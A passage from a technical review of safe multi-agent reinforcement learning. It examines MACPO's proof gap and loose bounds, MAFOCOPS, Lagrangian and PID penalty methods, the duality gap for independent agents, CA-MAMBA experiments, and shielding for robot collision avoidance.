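This argument requires exact advantages for every state and action, and it uses the maximum KL divergence across states rather than the average. The starting policy must also be feasible, because an infeasible policy leaves no room for cost to increase. The formal model assumes that an agent's cost at each step depends only on the state and its own action.

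### A gap in the proof

The last assumption is too weak for the lemma. The exact formula for a change in cost uses the advantage of the team's joint action. The proof replaces this with the advantage of agent i's own action, which is calculated as if the teammates still followed their old policies. But teammates influence the next state, and through it the agent's later costs.

The lemma fails in a small example. One agent controls a gate. If it opens the gate, a robot rolls into a corridor where it incurs a cost of 1 at every step. The robot's own actions never affect its cost, so its cost advantages, surrogate cost and ν are all zero. The lemma therefore implies that the robot's expected cost cannot rise. Yet if the gate agent goes from opening the gate in 1% of episodes to 50%, the robot's expected discounted cost rises from about 1 to about 50.

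The lemma holds as written only if teammates have no influence on an agent's later costs. That excludes the red-light example from the same paper and the speed-limited Ant, where both agents incur the same cost. With a shared cost like that, the two surrogate increases of 0.5 in the budget example would use the whole budget of 1, leaving nothing for the error allowances of 0.5. Smaller steps do not fix this, because a teammate's direct effect shrinks in proportion to the step, while the allowance, which is based on KL divergence, shrinks roughly with the square of the step.

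The natural fix is to treat cost like reward, so that each agent's surrogate cost reflects the policies already updated in that round. Zheng and colleagues describe MACPO in this form for a single shared cost. They also describe a related method, IsCPO, which passes information from each agent's update to the next so that later agents can account for earlier effects on a shared constraint. If each agent had its own cost, every update would have to consider the effect on teammates' costs as well as the agent's own.

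### Starting from an unsafe policy

According to its pseudocode, the idealised algorithm allows unsafe initial policies, but the theorem does not cover them. If the Ant starts with an expected cost of 40 and a limit of 25, its budget is −15. The formula for the permitted KL divergence then gives a negative number, so no update qualifies, even one that leaves the policy unchanged.

Setting aside the gap in the lemma, the theorem gives only a conditional guarantee that if some policy in the sequence is feasible, the later ones are too. It does not establish how long it takes to reach a feasible policy, how high cost may go on the way, or whether reward improves in the meantime. The recovery step is a sensible way to reach a feasible policy, but it has no guarantee of its own on these points.

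How much this matters depends on the task. The speed-limited Ant usually starts within its cost limit because it cannot yet run, but a robot that at first falls over or stumbles into walls does not.

*TRIDENT* (2026) addresses this phase more directly. It keeps the sequential trust-region updates but fixes their order, and it requires each new policy to move closer to the safe set. It enforces this requirement with learned critics, so the result still depends on their accuracy.

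### What the practical algorithm leaves out

Gu and colleagues write in their review of the field that MACPO satisfies its constraints "theoretically" at each iteration and that it requires a lot of computation. The practical algorithm differs from the idealised one in several ways.

| Idealised algorithm | Practical algorithm | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Adds an error allowance to each agent's predicted cost | Leaves out the allowance | An update may be predicted to land exactly on the limit, with no room for error |
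| Limits the KL divergence in every state | Limits the average over recorded states | The policy may change a lot in rare states |
| Uses the exact surrogates and KL divergence | Uses linear and quadratic approximations | The proposed step may miss the real constraint |
| Uses exact costs and advantages | Estimates them from samples | The team may appear feasible when it is not |
| Assumes a solution to each update problem | Tries a limited number of step sizes, with a recovery step as backup | The search may fail, or cost may stay above the limit for several updates |

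The missing allowance is the largest departure, because it is the part of the bound that covers prediction error.

The average KL divergence between the old and new policies can be small even when the policy changes a lot in a few states. Gu and colleagues limited this average to 0.0065 in their simulated robot experiments. An update with a KL divergence of 0.65 in 1% of states and zero elsewhere meets that limit. If the Ant is about to cross the speed threshold in those states, the average is a poor measure of the risk that it will.

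Sampling error can be just as serious. The original settings use batches of 16,000 steps, or 16 full-length episodes. The Ant in the earlier example, which speeds for 10 steps in 90% of episodes and for 150 steps in the rest, has a mean cost of 24. But about 19% of its batches would contain none of the 150-step episodes and so have a mean cost of 10. The next update would then use a cost estimate 15 below the limit, when the true mean is only 1 below. A cost critic can reduce some of this noise by retaining what it learned from earlier batches, but those batches are subject to the same sampling error.

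Zheng and colleagues reach the same conclusion about practical MACPO updates, citing sampling error, local approximations and the finite line search.

### How large the bounds are

Even where the mathematics holds, the bounds are too loose to say anything about a limit of 25. CPO's guarantee for a single update is

J(new) ≤ d + √(2δ) γ ε / (1 − γ)²,

where ε is the largest expected cost advantage, in absolute value, that the new policy has in any state. With δ = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, the excess is 0.141 × 0.99 × 10,000, or about 1,400. The bound therefore allows a discounted cost of 1,425. But a robot that incurs a cost of 1 at every step forever has a discounted cost of only 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 100. Every possible policy satisfies the bound, including one that ignores cost altogether.

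An ε of 1 is arguably too pessimistic, because ε shrinks as the new policy gets closer to the old one. If no single action has a cost advantage larger than 1 and the KL divergence is at most 0.01 in every state, ε is at most about 0.14. The excess is then at most 198, which is still about twice the largest possible cost.

MACPO's bound has the same problem. If each of two agents moved by a KL divergence of 0.0065 in every state, the error allowance would be 39,600 × 0.013, or about 515. To keep the allowance within a budget of 1, the agents' maximum KL divergences could add up to at most 0.000025. For a single torque, a KL divergence of that size shifts the mean by about 0.7% of a standard deviation. The practical setting allows each agent about 260 times as much and limits only the average KL divergence across states. Steps small enough to fit the budget would make training extremely slow,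 and Achiam and colleagues chose a trust region over the fully guaranteed version of CPO's update for the same reason.

MACPO's coefficient is 39,600 at γ = 0.99, mostly because of the factor 1/(1 − γ)². The effective horizon at this γ is about 100 steps. The bound multiplies by 100 once because a changed action can lead to unfamiliar states for the rest of that horizon, and again because cost can build up in those states. Lowering γ to 0.9 reduces the coefficient to 360, but the agents then largely ignore costs more than a few dozen steps ahead.

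These bounds show that, with exact quantities and sufficiently small steps, a policy can improve while its cost stays within the limit. They also show that the surrogate cost is a reasonable guide to which steps are safe. Only measurements can show whether a particular Ant's cost stayed below 25 during training.

### The original experiments

In 2021, Gu and colleagues tested MACPO on teams that jointly controlled an Ant, a HalfCheetah or a longer robot made of linked Ants. The Ants incurred a cost of 1 for each step in which they came within 1.8 metres of a wall or toppled over. The HalfCheetah incurred a cost when it came too close to a moving obstacle. The cost limits were low, at 0.2 for the Ant, 1 for the linked Ants and 5 for the HalfCheetah. In another task, two robot arms had to insert a peg into a hole. Gu and colleagues ran each method five times.

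Some of the initial policies were unsafe. Gu and colleagues report that the costs of both MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian, a learned-penalty method from the same paper, fell quickly and then stayed within the limits. Three methods that ignore cost kept violating the limits. One of these, HAPPO, earned at least as much reward as the constrained methods on every task.

Gu and colleagues contrast "hard" constraint handling in MACPO with "soft" handling in MAPPO-Lagrangian. MACPO solves a constrained problem at every update and checks the result with a line search, which they say explains its steady decline in cost. MAPPO-Lagrangian takes five gradient steps on a penalised objective, which may be too few early in training, but it generally earned more reward than MACPO. For one linked-Ant task, Gu and colleagues' code repository has a demonstration video of each method, labelled "unsafe" for MAPPO-Lagrangian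 and "safe" for MACPO. These labels fit the contrast, but one video per method cannot show how often either is unsafe.

MACPO's line search rejects updates whose estimated cost is too high, but the estimate can be wrong, so the constraint is not strictly hard. The runs that began with unsafe policies also violated their limits at the start, so they are evidence that the method recovers from violations, not that it complies throughout training. Later results vary by task. In 2026 reruns, MACPO ended within the limit on Shmueli and Shperberg's speed-limited robots but met a shared constraint in fewer than 10% of test episodes on Zheng and colleagues' transport tasks.

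### MAFOCOPS: a simpler update

Two years later, in *Multi-Agent First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues proposed a replacement for MACPO's update. They argue that its approximations often make updates infeasible, and that the resulting recovery steps waste samples. Their method, MAFOCOPS, still updates agents in sequence but splits each agent's update into two steps.

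The first part ignores the neural network and asks which action probabilities would be best in each state. The answer has a simple form:

π*(a|s) ∝ π_old(a|s) × exp[(reward advantage − ν × cost advantage) / λ]

Actions with a high reward advantage become more likely, and actions with a high cost advantage become less likely. Here ν is the weight on cost, unrelated to the coefficient in MACPO's bound, and λ controls how strongly the probabilities change. The second part trains the network to match these target probabilities with ordinary gradient steps. It skips recorded states in which the policy has moved too far, and it stops early if the average KL divergence exceeds δ. This avoids MACPO's second-order calculations, which become slow as the team grows. On the Ant, training speed fell from 218 steps per second with two agents to 73 with eight for MACPO, and from 270 to 115 for MAFOCOPS.

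Zhao and colleagues derive a worst-case bound on each agent's cost for updates from a feasible policy:

Jⁱ(new) ≤ limit + [2γ max|Aⁱ| / (1 − γ)²] × (δ¹ + δ² + … + δⁿ),

where δʰ is the largest KL divergence that agent h's update may have. The coefficient is half of MACPO's because the proof uses a sharper inequality. With γ = 0.99 and a largest cost advantage of 1, it is 19,800. At their setting of 0.0125, two agents could exceed the limit by 495 and eight agents by 1,980, against a largest possible discounted cost of 100 when no step costs more than 1. The proof also takes over the own-action step from MACPO's, so it has the same gap.

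The bound applies to the ideal target probabilities with the best values of ν and λ. In practice, Zhao and colleagues fix λ and adjust ν gradually:

ν ← ν + α × (measured cost − limit), kept between 0 and a maximum

MAFOCOPS updates its cost multiplier, ν, by the same rule as a learned penalty. Achiam and colleagues point out that such a rule guarantees compliance only once training has converged, whereas CPO recalculates its multiplier at every update to enforce the constraint. With the published step size of 0.00005, a cost 100 above the limit raises ν by only 0.005 per update. Zhao and colleagues classify MAFOCOPS as a hard-constraint method alongside MACPO, but during training it controls cost more like a penalty method.

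Their experiments set cost limits of 50 for the Ant, 30 for the HalfCheetah and 25 for the linked Ants on most team splits, with 10 million training steps and five runs per task. They report that all three constrained methods met the limits and that MAFOCOPS performed best overall. On a harder task with two robot hands, MAPPO-Lagrangian was slow to become safe, and then its cost dropped suddenly. Zhao and colleagues saw a similar pattern with MAFOCOPS.

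The cost was also more sensitive to settings than the reward was. On one linked-Ant task, the final cost ranged from 12% to 33% of HAPPO's when only the maximum value of ν was changed. The plots show the median of the five runs and a band from the 25th to the 75th percentile. That band leaves out the highest and lowest runs, so one run could stay above the limit without appearing in the plot.

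## Do learned penalties bring cost down to the limit and keep it there?

A learned-penalty method increases the penalty only after cost exceeds the limit, and keeps increasing it until cost comes down. It does not check beforehand whether an update will keep cost within the limit. In experiments, these methods have often brought average cost close to the limit. However, the standard guarantee covers only the average over training, and cost can exceed the limit for hundreds of episodes while the penalty grows.

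### From a limit to a penalty

The method combines the expected reward J_R, the expected cost J_C and the limit d in one function, the Lagrangian:

L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ × (J_C(π) − d), with λ ≥ 0

Here π is the joint policy and λ is the Lagrange multiplier. The task is to find the policy with the highest L when λ takes the value that makes L smallest for that policy. Gu and colleagues explain why this solves the constrained problem. If a policy exceeds the limit, a large enough λ can make L arbitrarily negative. If the policy is within the limit, the bracket is zero or negative, so L is smallest at λ = 0, where it equals the reward. The solution is therefore the policy with the highest reward among those within the limit.

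Suppose an Ant can follow one of two policies under a cost limit of 25. The slow policy earns a reward of 1,000 at a cost of 20, and the fast one earns 1,800 at a cost of 60. With a penalty multiplier of λ, their values are 1,000 + 5λ and 1,800 − 35λ. The fast policy scores higher when λ is below 20, and the slow one scores higher when λ is above 20.

The designer does not know this value in advance, so the algorithm searches for it by alternating two steps, which Zheng and colleagues write in this form:

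policy step: θ ← θ + η_θ × (gradient of L with respect to θ)

multiplier step: λ ← max(0, λ + η × (J_C − d))

θ stands for the parameters of the policy networks, and η_θ and η are step sizes. The policy step improves the trade-off between reward and cost at the current λ. The multiplier step comes from the derivative of L with respect to λ, which is −(J_C − d). To make L smaller, λ must rise when cost is above the limit and fall when it is below.

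With η = 0.01 and λ starting at zero, the Ant begins with the fast policy. This policy exceeds the cost limit by 35, so λ rises by 0.35 per update. After 58 updates λ passes 20, and the Ant switches to the slow policy. That policy is 5 below the limit, so λ falls by 0.05 per update, and after seven updates the Ant switches back. From then on, it uses the fast policy in one update out of eight. Its average cost is (60 + 7 × 20)/8 = 25, exactly the limit, but every eighth policy has a cost of 60. A neural network can usually learn an intermediate speed, so real training need not switch this sharply.

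### How MAPPO-Lagrangian updates the team

MAPPO-Lagrangian applies this idea to a team. It updates the agents in sequence, as MACPO does, but replaces MACPO's constrained problem and line search with ordinary gradient steps. Each agent has a multiplier for each of its costs. With one cost, it scores every recorded action by a combined advantage:

A = reward advantage − λ × cost advantage

The agent then adjusts its policy to maximise the average of

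min(r × A, clip(r, 0.8, 1.2) × A),

where r is the action's new probability divided by its old one, and the clip function replaces values outside the range with the nearest end of it. If A is positive, the objective stops growing once the action is 1.2 times as likely as before. If A is negative, there is nothing more to gain once the action is 0.8 times as likely. This removes the incentive for large changes without the expensive calculations of a trust-region step. The algorithm makes five passes over the data in this way. No step rejects an update because its predicted cost is too high, so any correction has to come from later changes in λ.

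In Gu and colleagues' published pseudocode, λ depends on the cost critic's predictions, not directly on the total cost of each episode. After each pass, the algorithm calculates (1 − γ) × (mean predicted cost − limit), adds the cost advantages weighted by the new policy, and changes λ by 0.001 times the result. The first term estimates how far the old policy was from the limit, and the second estimates how the update has changed that distance.

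Because the critic predicts discounted cost, λ can stay at zero even when the episode cost is far above the limit. An Ant that speeds in one step out of five has a discounted future cost of about 0.2/(1 − 0.99) = 20. With a limit of 25 and an accurate critic, λ would not rise, even though the Ant speeds for 200 steps per episode.

The pseudocode also resets λ to zero at the start of every agent's update. Even with a predicted cost 75 above the limit, the first term would raise λ by only about 0.004 over the five passes, too little to have much effect. The published settings list a "Lagrangian coef" of 0.78, which does not appear in the pseudocode. This coefficient is probably the starting value of λ in the program, which would help explain how the method reduced cost so quickly in the original experiments.

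Later methods set λ from measured costs. Zheng and colleagues use the mean undiscounted cost of the episodes collected for each update, while Shmueli and Shperberg use the cost of the latest finished episode. The cost of one episode is noisier than a mean, but neither method needs a critic to detect that the team is over its limit.

### What the multiplier guarantees

The standard guarantee follows from adding up the multiplier steps. Let Cₖ be the cost used in update k. Because the cut-off at zero can only raise λ,

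λₖ₊₁ ≥ λₖ + η(Cₖ − d).

Rearranging gives Cₖ − d ≤ (λₖ₊₁ − λₖ)/η. When one adds this up over K updates, all the intermediate values of λ cancel, and dividing by K leaves

average of (Cₖ − d) ≤ (λ_K − λ₀)/(ηK).

The average excess cost is therefore at most the total growth of the multiplier λ divided by the product of the step size and the number of updates. If λ levels off, this bound shrinks towards zero as updates continue, so the long-run average cost is at most the limit d.

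Shmueli and Shperberg prove this for their method, CA-MAMBA, and extend the result to expected cost. Four parallel workers collect episodes and may finish them out of order, which biases the sum of expected costs by at most six times the largest possible episode cost. The bias in the average therefore shrinks to zero as K grows.

The guarantee bounds only the average excess cost across policies, so any one policy can still be far over the limit. Suppose the limit is 25 and the policies' costs alternate between 50 and 0. Each 50 raises λ by 25η and each 0 lowers it by the same amount, so λ returns to its starting value after every pair. The average excess is zero, as the bound requires, yet half the policies cost twice the limit. The average excess is also zero if one policy in 40 costs 1,000 and the other 39 cost nothing, and the team keeps the policy that costs 1,000 if training stops there.

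Over a finite run, even the average can be well above the limit. CA-MAMBA changes λ by 0.00004 times the excess after each episode. In the two-agent HalfCheetah runs with a limit of 25, λ ended at about 0.44 after roughly 1,000 episodes. The bound on the average excess is 0.44/(0.00004 × 1,000) = 11, which allows an average training cost of up to 36.

By the same arithmetic, a multiplier that starts near zero can grow only when cost exceeds the limit. At this step size, raising λ to 0.5 takes a total excess of at least 12,500. On the two-agent Ant, CA-MAMBA accumulated an excess of about 14,500 in its first million interactions, mostly between interactions 600,000 and 900,000. MACPO had almost no excess over the same number of interactions, but its robot had barely learned to move.

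The bound is also uninformative if λ keeps growing. Shmueli and Shperberg construct a case with two actions and a cost limit of zero. The unsafe action has a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, and the safe action has zero reward and zero cost. The agent learns from a cost model that was trained without examples of the unsafe outcome and predicts zero cost for both actions. The penalty, λ times the predicted cost, stays at zero however large λ becomes, so the agent always chooses the unsafe action. Measured cost exceeds the limit at every update, but the policy step has no information about which action to avoid.

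If the policy and λ settle, the expected cost is at or below the limit, and it equals the limit whenever λ is above zero. The proof does not establish that they will settle.

### Overshoot, oscillation and PID control

Apart from the cut-off at zero, λ is a running total of past excess, so cost is prone to swing around the limit. Suppose an Ant's cost is 80 and falling towards the limit of 25. λ keeps rising until cost reaches 25, so the penalty is strongest at that point. Cost then tends to fall well below 25 while λ comes down. By the time the penalty is weak enough for the Ant to speed up again, it may be too weak to keep cost under the limit.

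CA-MAMBA's mean cost on the HalfCheetah rose and fell around its limit of 25. The mean was 30.1 after 100,000 interactions, 5.4 after 500,000, 37.6 after 800,000, 3.9 after 900,000 and 16.6 after a million. λ rose to 0.64 during the early violation and fell once cost was below the limit. Shmueli and Shperberg report no oscillation in these runs, and some of the later movement may be noise because each figure averages only about five episodes from each of three runs.

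The pattern is clearer in single-agent work. OmniSafe's *Case Study*, from the documentation of a safe-learning library, compares methods on four tasks, with five runs each and ten million steps per run. The cost of PPO-Lagrangian, the single-agent counterpart of MAPPO-Lagrangian, often oscillated strongly. The *Case Study* attributes this to the difficulty of choosing the initial multiplier and its step size. Cost reached much smaller extremes in a version with a proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller. The plots omit data points more than three standard deviations from the mean, so they may hide the worst violations of both methods.

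PID control is a standard engineering technique, used in thermostats and cruise control. With e for the current excess, C − d, it sets

λ = max(0, K_P × e + K_I × (sum of all e so far) + K_D × (latest change in e)).

The designer chooses the three K values, called gains. The sum has the same effect as the ordinary multiplier rule. The proportional term, K_P × e, responds to a violation immediately and disappears when the violation ends. The derivative term, K_D × (latest change in e), raises the penalty while cost is rising and lowers it while cost is falling, so the penalty adjusts before cost reaches the limit.

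Suppose excess cost jumps from 0 to 40, then falls to 20 and to 0. With K_I = 0.001 and the other two gains at 0.01, the penalties are:

| Excess cost | λ with the sum alone | λ with PID |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.04 | 0.84 |
| 20 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| 0 | 0.06 | 0 |

With PID, the penalty is 21 times as large at the start of the violation and zero by the end. The designer has to choose three gains instead of one step size, and gains that work well on one task can fail badly on another.

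### Why the best penalty can still fail a team

The *duality gap* is the difference between the highest reward achievable within the cost limit and the best penalised value at the best multiplier. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) proves that this gap is zero for a single agent. Chen, Huang and Zhou (2024), in *On the Duality Gap of Constrained Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, prove that it can be above zero for a team whose agents choose their actions independently. The ICLR website lists their paper as *On the Hardness of Constrained Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*.

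The example has two agents that repeatedly choose left or right. The team earns a reward of 1 whenever the choices match. Two constraints require both agents to go left in at least 1/16 of steps and both to go right in at least 1/16. Each required minimum works like a cost limit, with a cost of 1 for each step in which the required event does not happen. The discount factor is 1/2, so a team that always matches earns 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2.

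If the agents could see the same coin toss, they would both go left on heads and right on tails. They would always match, meet both constraints and earn 2. Agents with separate coins would match only half the time. The best they can do independently is for each to go left with probability 1/4, or each with probability 3/4. In the first case, they go left together in 1/16 of steps and right together in 9/16, which earns 2 × 10/16 = 1.25.

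No penalty leads them to this solution. The two multipliers act as bonuses for going left together and for going right together. The agents do best by always making the choice with the larger bonus, which breaks the other constraint. The penalised value at the best multipliers is 2, so the gap is 2 − 1.25 = 0.75. When Chen and colleagues simulated the learned-penalty algorithm, it alternated between "always left" and "always right". Each policy is infeasible alone, but a mixture of the two could satisfy the constraints, as with the costs of 50 and 0.

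A single controller can turn such a mixture into one policy by using a coin toss to choose both agents' actions. Independent agents can't do this because their choices must be statistically independent in every state. Their set of possible behaviours is therefore not convex, meaning that a mixture of two allowed behaviours may not be allowed. *Cooperative Multi-Agent Constrained POMDPs* (2023) proves a zero gap for a related cooperative model, but its proof uses a theorem that requires a convex set of policies.

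Chen and colleagues also bound the average constraint violation of a learned-penalty algorithm's policies. One part of the bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the number of updates, and the other stays at twice the duality gap however long training lasts. *A Distributed Primal-Dual Method for Constrained Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with General Parameterization* (2024) notes that this gap persists for parametric policies, such as neural networks.

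Dropping the multiplier does not always work. Chen and colleagues tested an alternative that improves reward when all constraints hold and otherwise tries to satisfy a violated one. It came close to the best independent policy in the left-right example. In a second example, it never reached a feasible policy from certain starting points, while the learned-penalty algorithm found the optimum in one iteration.

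These small constructed problems do not show how large the gap is for an Ant or a StarCraft team. Shmueli and Shperberg acknowledge that the best penalty may miss the constrained optimum, and they treat the penalised objective only as a useful training signal.

### Six ways to set the penalty in StarCraft

CA-MAMBA allows multiplier rules to be compared while the rest of the method stays the same. It records real episodes and trains a world model, a neural network that predicts each agent's observations and cost and the team's reward. It then simulates 14 steps at a time from recorded situations and updates the agents on these simulated steps with a clipped update like MAPPO-Lagrangian's.

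CA-MAMBA rescales the reward and cost advantages separately, each to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, before combining them. A multiplier of 1 therefore gives them equal weight, whatever their original units.

Shmueli and Shperberg compared six rules at a cost limit of zero on the StarCraft map 8m, which has eight units on each side. Each rule had three runs of 100,000 interactions, and the results come from the last 5,000. The fixed multipliers are the cost coefficients from the earlier StarCraft example.

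| Rule for λ | Final λ | Mean cost (limit 0) | Battles won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 0 | 0 | 5.28 | 63% |
| Learned from imagined cost | 0.22 | 2.49 | 95% |
| Learned from measured cost | 0.54 | 2.05 | 95% |
| Fixed at 1 | 1 | 1.75 | 97% |
| Fixed at 5 | 5 | 8.00 | 0% |
| PID on measured cost | 8.28 | 8.00 | 0% |

No rule met the limit. Agents that ignored the limit had more than twice the cost of agents trained with either learned multiplier, and they also won more battles. The measured-cost multiplier rose further than the imagined-cost one, as expected given that the world model underestimated real cost. The difference in final cost, 2.05 against 2.49, is about one standard deviation, so three runs are too few to establish that measured cost works better. The difference between the measured-cost rule and a fixed multiplier of 1 is even smaller.

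With a limit of zero, λ can only rise. Each unit of cost adds 0.00004 to it, so reaching 0.54 took a total cost of about 13,500 over the run. On four other maps with the same limit, λ ended between 0.025 and 0.50, so cost always had less weight than reward.

### Tight and loose limits on the HalfCheetah

Shmueli and Shperberg repeated the comparison on the two-agent HalfCheetah, with three runs of a million interactions per setting. In this table, "learned" means learned from measured cost. They ran the fixed multiplier of 1 twice at each limit.

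| Rule for λ | Reward, limit 5 | Cost, limit 5 | Runs within 5 | Reward, limit 25 | Cost, limit 25 | Runs within 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned | 1,974 | 18.2 | 1 of 3 | 2,527 | 16.6 | 3 of 3 |
| PID | 2,077 | 6.1 | 1 of 3 | 1,555 | 25.3 | 2 of 3 |
| Fixed at 1, first set | 1,954 | 0.6 | 3 of 3 | 2,282 | 2.7 | 3 of 3 |
| Fixed at 1, second set | 1,985 | 2.4 | 3 of 3 | 1,905 | 1.2 | 3 of 3 |
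| Fixed at 0 | 2,683 | 473.7 | 0 of 3 | 2,550 | 399.5 | 0 of 3 |

The paper does not give the number of runs that met the limit of 25 with the learned multiplier. However, the three runs had a mean cost of 16.6 and a standard deviation of 2.0, so none could have exceeded 19 and all three were within the limit.

At limit 5, the fixed multiplier gave far lower cost than the learned one and about the same reward. A fixed multiplier does not depend on the limit, so its four sets of runs are 12 repeats of one experiment. The reported means and standard deviations imply that all 12 ended below 5, so the agents had accurate enough cost information to meet that limit. The learned multiplier missed it because λ rose too slowly.

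With a fixed multiplier, as with any fixed penalty, the designer cannot choose the resulting cost. At a limit of 25, the fixed multiplier left most of the allowance unused and produced 10% less reward than the learned multiplier in one set and 25% less in the other.

PID came closer to the tight limit than the ordinary learned multiplier, but still missed it. In an earlier set of three runs with the same gains, its mean cost was 5.2, just over the limit, and in one of those runs λ hit its cap of 100. At a limit of 25, PID had a higher cost and a lower reward than the ordinary learned multiplier, so its faster response did not help there.

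### Why the learned multiplier was too slow

CA-MAMBA updates λ four times after each episode, with a step size of 0.00001. At a limit of 5, an episode that costs 10 exceeds the limit by 5 and raises λ by 4 × 0.00001 × 5 = 0.0002. A million interactions on HalfCheetah is 1,000 episodes, so if every episode cost 10, λ would rise by only 0.2 over the run. For λ to rise from 0 to 1, the average cost would have to be 30, six times the limit.

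Meanwhile, the robot was learning to run faster. Its mean cost was 7.0 after 700,000 interactions, 10.6 after 800,000, 15.1 after 900,000 and 18.2 at the end of training. Violations of that size raise the multiplier λ by only about 0.09 over the last 300,000 interactions. Training stopped while cost was still rising, so these runs cannot show whether λ would eventually have brought it down. MAPPO-Lagrangian met the same limit after ten million interactions.

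A step size ten times larger brought the HalfCheetah's final cost down to 4.6, within the limit, but reward fell by 25% to 1,481. The mean cost had still been above the limit at 800,000 and 900,000 interactions. The faster rules also lowered cost on the two-agent Ant, but not to its limit of 0.2. Mean cost there was 24.3 with the standard step size, 4.1 with the larger one and 0.9 with PID, and reward was 2,268, 1,618 and 1,289 respectively.

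### Why too high a penalty also fails

On the HalfCheetah with a cost limit of 25, the standard step already met the limit, with a cost of 16.6. The larger step reduced cost to 0.0 by avoiding speeding that the limit allowed, and reward fell by more than half, from 2,527 to 1,149.

In StarCraft, too high a penalty also made cost worse. Shmueli and Shperberg used the PID gains they had chosen for the robot tasks, including a proportional gain (K_P) of 1. When a StarCraft team lost all eight units in a battle, the proportional term alone was therefore 8. The penalty λ passed 8 within 600 interactions, before the agents had learned to fight, so they learned to avoid combat instead. But avoiding combat also incurs a cost of 8, one for each surviving unit.

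The agents probably stopped fighting because their early experience linked fighting with losses. They then no longer collected examples of battles won with few casualties, and the penalty could not fall because the excess stayed at 8. A speeding robot can lower its cost, and then λ, by slowing down, but the StarCraft team could lower its cost only by learning to win, and the penalty discouraged the fighting it needed to learn from.

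## What does a shield guarantee?

A shield blocks or replaces unsafe actions before the agents execute them. If its model covers everything that can happen in the environment, it can prevent every violation of a safety rule, even during training. The rule usually forbids individual states, such as two robots occupying the same cell. Keeping total cost within a limit of 25 requires a shield that tracks the cost already incurred.

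### How a shield works

Suppose two robots share a corridor of six cells, numbered from left to right. Blue is in cell 2, Orange is in cell 4, and both are heading for cell 3. At each step, a robot can move left, move right or stay. ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, use a similar corridor to explain how they build a shield:

1. The designer writes the safety rule in linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events. Here the rule is □¬collision, where □ means "always" and ¬ means "not". The robots collide if they enter the same cell or swap cells.
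2. The designer supplies an abstract model that keeps only what matters for the rule. For the corridor, that is the gap between the robots and how each joint action changes it.
3. An algorithm treats safety as a game between the team and the environment. It starts with every state that satisfies the rule and deletes any state in which no joint action is certain to lead to a remaining state. Each deletion can leave other states without a safe action, so the algorithm repeats this until nothing changes. The remaining states form the *winning region*, from which the team can stay safe indefinitely.
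4. At run time, the shield lets a joint action through if every possible next state is in the winning region. Otherwise it substitutes a safe joint action that changes as few robots' choices as possible.

With the robots in cells 2 and 4, eight of the nine joint actions are safe. The exception is "Blue right, Orange left", which puts both robots in cell 3. The shield can make Orange stay and let Blue move. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues also give the corrected robot a small negative reward, so it can learn to avoid such actions.

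These robots can always stop, so the algorithm deletes no collision-free states. It can delete some when stopping takes time. Suppose a moving robot can only continue or brake, and a braking robot slides one more cell. If Blue is in cell 2 and Orange is in cell 4, both moving inwards, they have not collided yet, but both will reach cell 3 whatever they do. The algorithm deletes this state, so one step earlier, with the robots in cells 1 and 5, the shield has to make at least one of them brake.

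*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) calls a shield that replaces the agent's actions a *post-shield*. A *pre-shield* gives the agent a list of permitted actions before it chooses. Both can enforce the same rule, but they affect learning differently.

### One shield or several

ElSayed-Aly and colleagues first tested a centralised shield, which checks the actions of the whole team. They prove that the team never violates the rule if it starts in the winning region and the abstract model captures every way a violation could occur. The computation needed to build the shield grows exponentially with the number of agents, and they could not build one for more than two agents on their grid maps.

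Their factored version divides the map into blocks, each with its own shield. In the corridor, one shield could cover cells 1 to 3 and another cells 4 to 6. To move from cell 4 to cell 3, Orange sends a request to leave the second shield and join the first. If Blue is staying in cell 3, the first shield rejects the request and Orange must stay in cell 4. The factored version gives the same guarantee as the centralised shield, but robots may lose time waiting at borders.

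On four grid maps with two robots, there were no collisions in evaluation with either the centralised shield or the factored shields. The same learning algorithm without a shield averaged between 0.2 and 0.9 collisions. Reward was often higher with a shield, but it depended on the type of shield. On one map, reward was 30 without a shield, 38 with factored shields and 74 with the centralised shield.

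The difference was larger in training. Four simulated robots had to cross each other's paths in two navigation tasks, each with 20,000 training episodes. Without a shield, they collided about 207 times in the first task and 14,419 times in the second. With factored shields, they never collided, but in the second task they earned less reward than the unshielded robots.

Larger collision penalties were not a substitute for a shield. When ElSayed-Aly and colleagues raised the penalty for independent learners, some still collided, and on two maps the robots stopped trying to reach their targets.

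### Shields that look a few steps ahead

*Model-based Dynamic Shielding for Safe and Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Xiao, Lyu and Dolan, 2023) reduces waiting at borders by letting shields move with the robots. Each robot starts with its own shield. Shields merge when robots come close together and split again when the robots separate. The algorithm solves the safety game only for the next *k* steps, which makes it fast enough to run during an episode.

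Xiao and colleagues prove that every step is safe, but the short horizon means the shield can later run out of safe actions. When the sliding robots are in cells 1 and 5, a shield that looks one step ahead allows both to continue, because cells 2 and 4 are still collision-free. At the next step, it has no safe action left. A longer horizon solves this example but may fail for robots that need more distance to stop. *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling, 2024) makes the same general objection, that a *k*-step shield does not guarantee safety indefinitely.

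In the experiments with known dynamics, shielded teams of 4, 8 and 12 robots had no collisions in testing on two navigation tasks. With a safety penalty instead of a shield, collisions in one task rose from 1.3 with four robots to 38.2 with twelve.

Xiao and colleagues then replaced the known dynamics with a neural network trained on 300,000 rollouts. The robots collected these rollouts without a shield, so nothing prevented collisions during data collection. In testing, the share of collision-free steps stayed above 90%, which is weak for a method meant to provide formal safety. Even at 95%, a 25-step episode would average more than one step with a collision.

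Model error may not be the only cause. In the same experiment, Xiao and colleagues removed the brake action, so the shield may sometimes have had no safe alternative.

### Local shields that rely on promises

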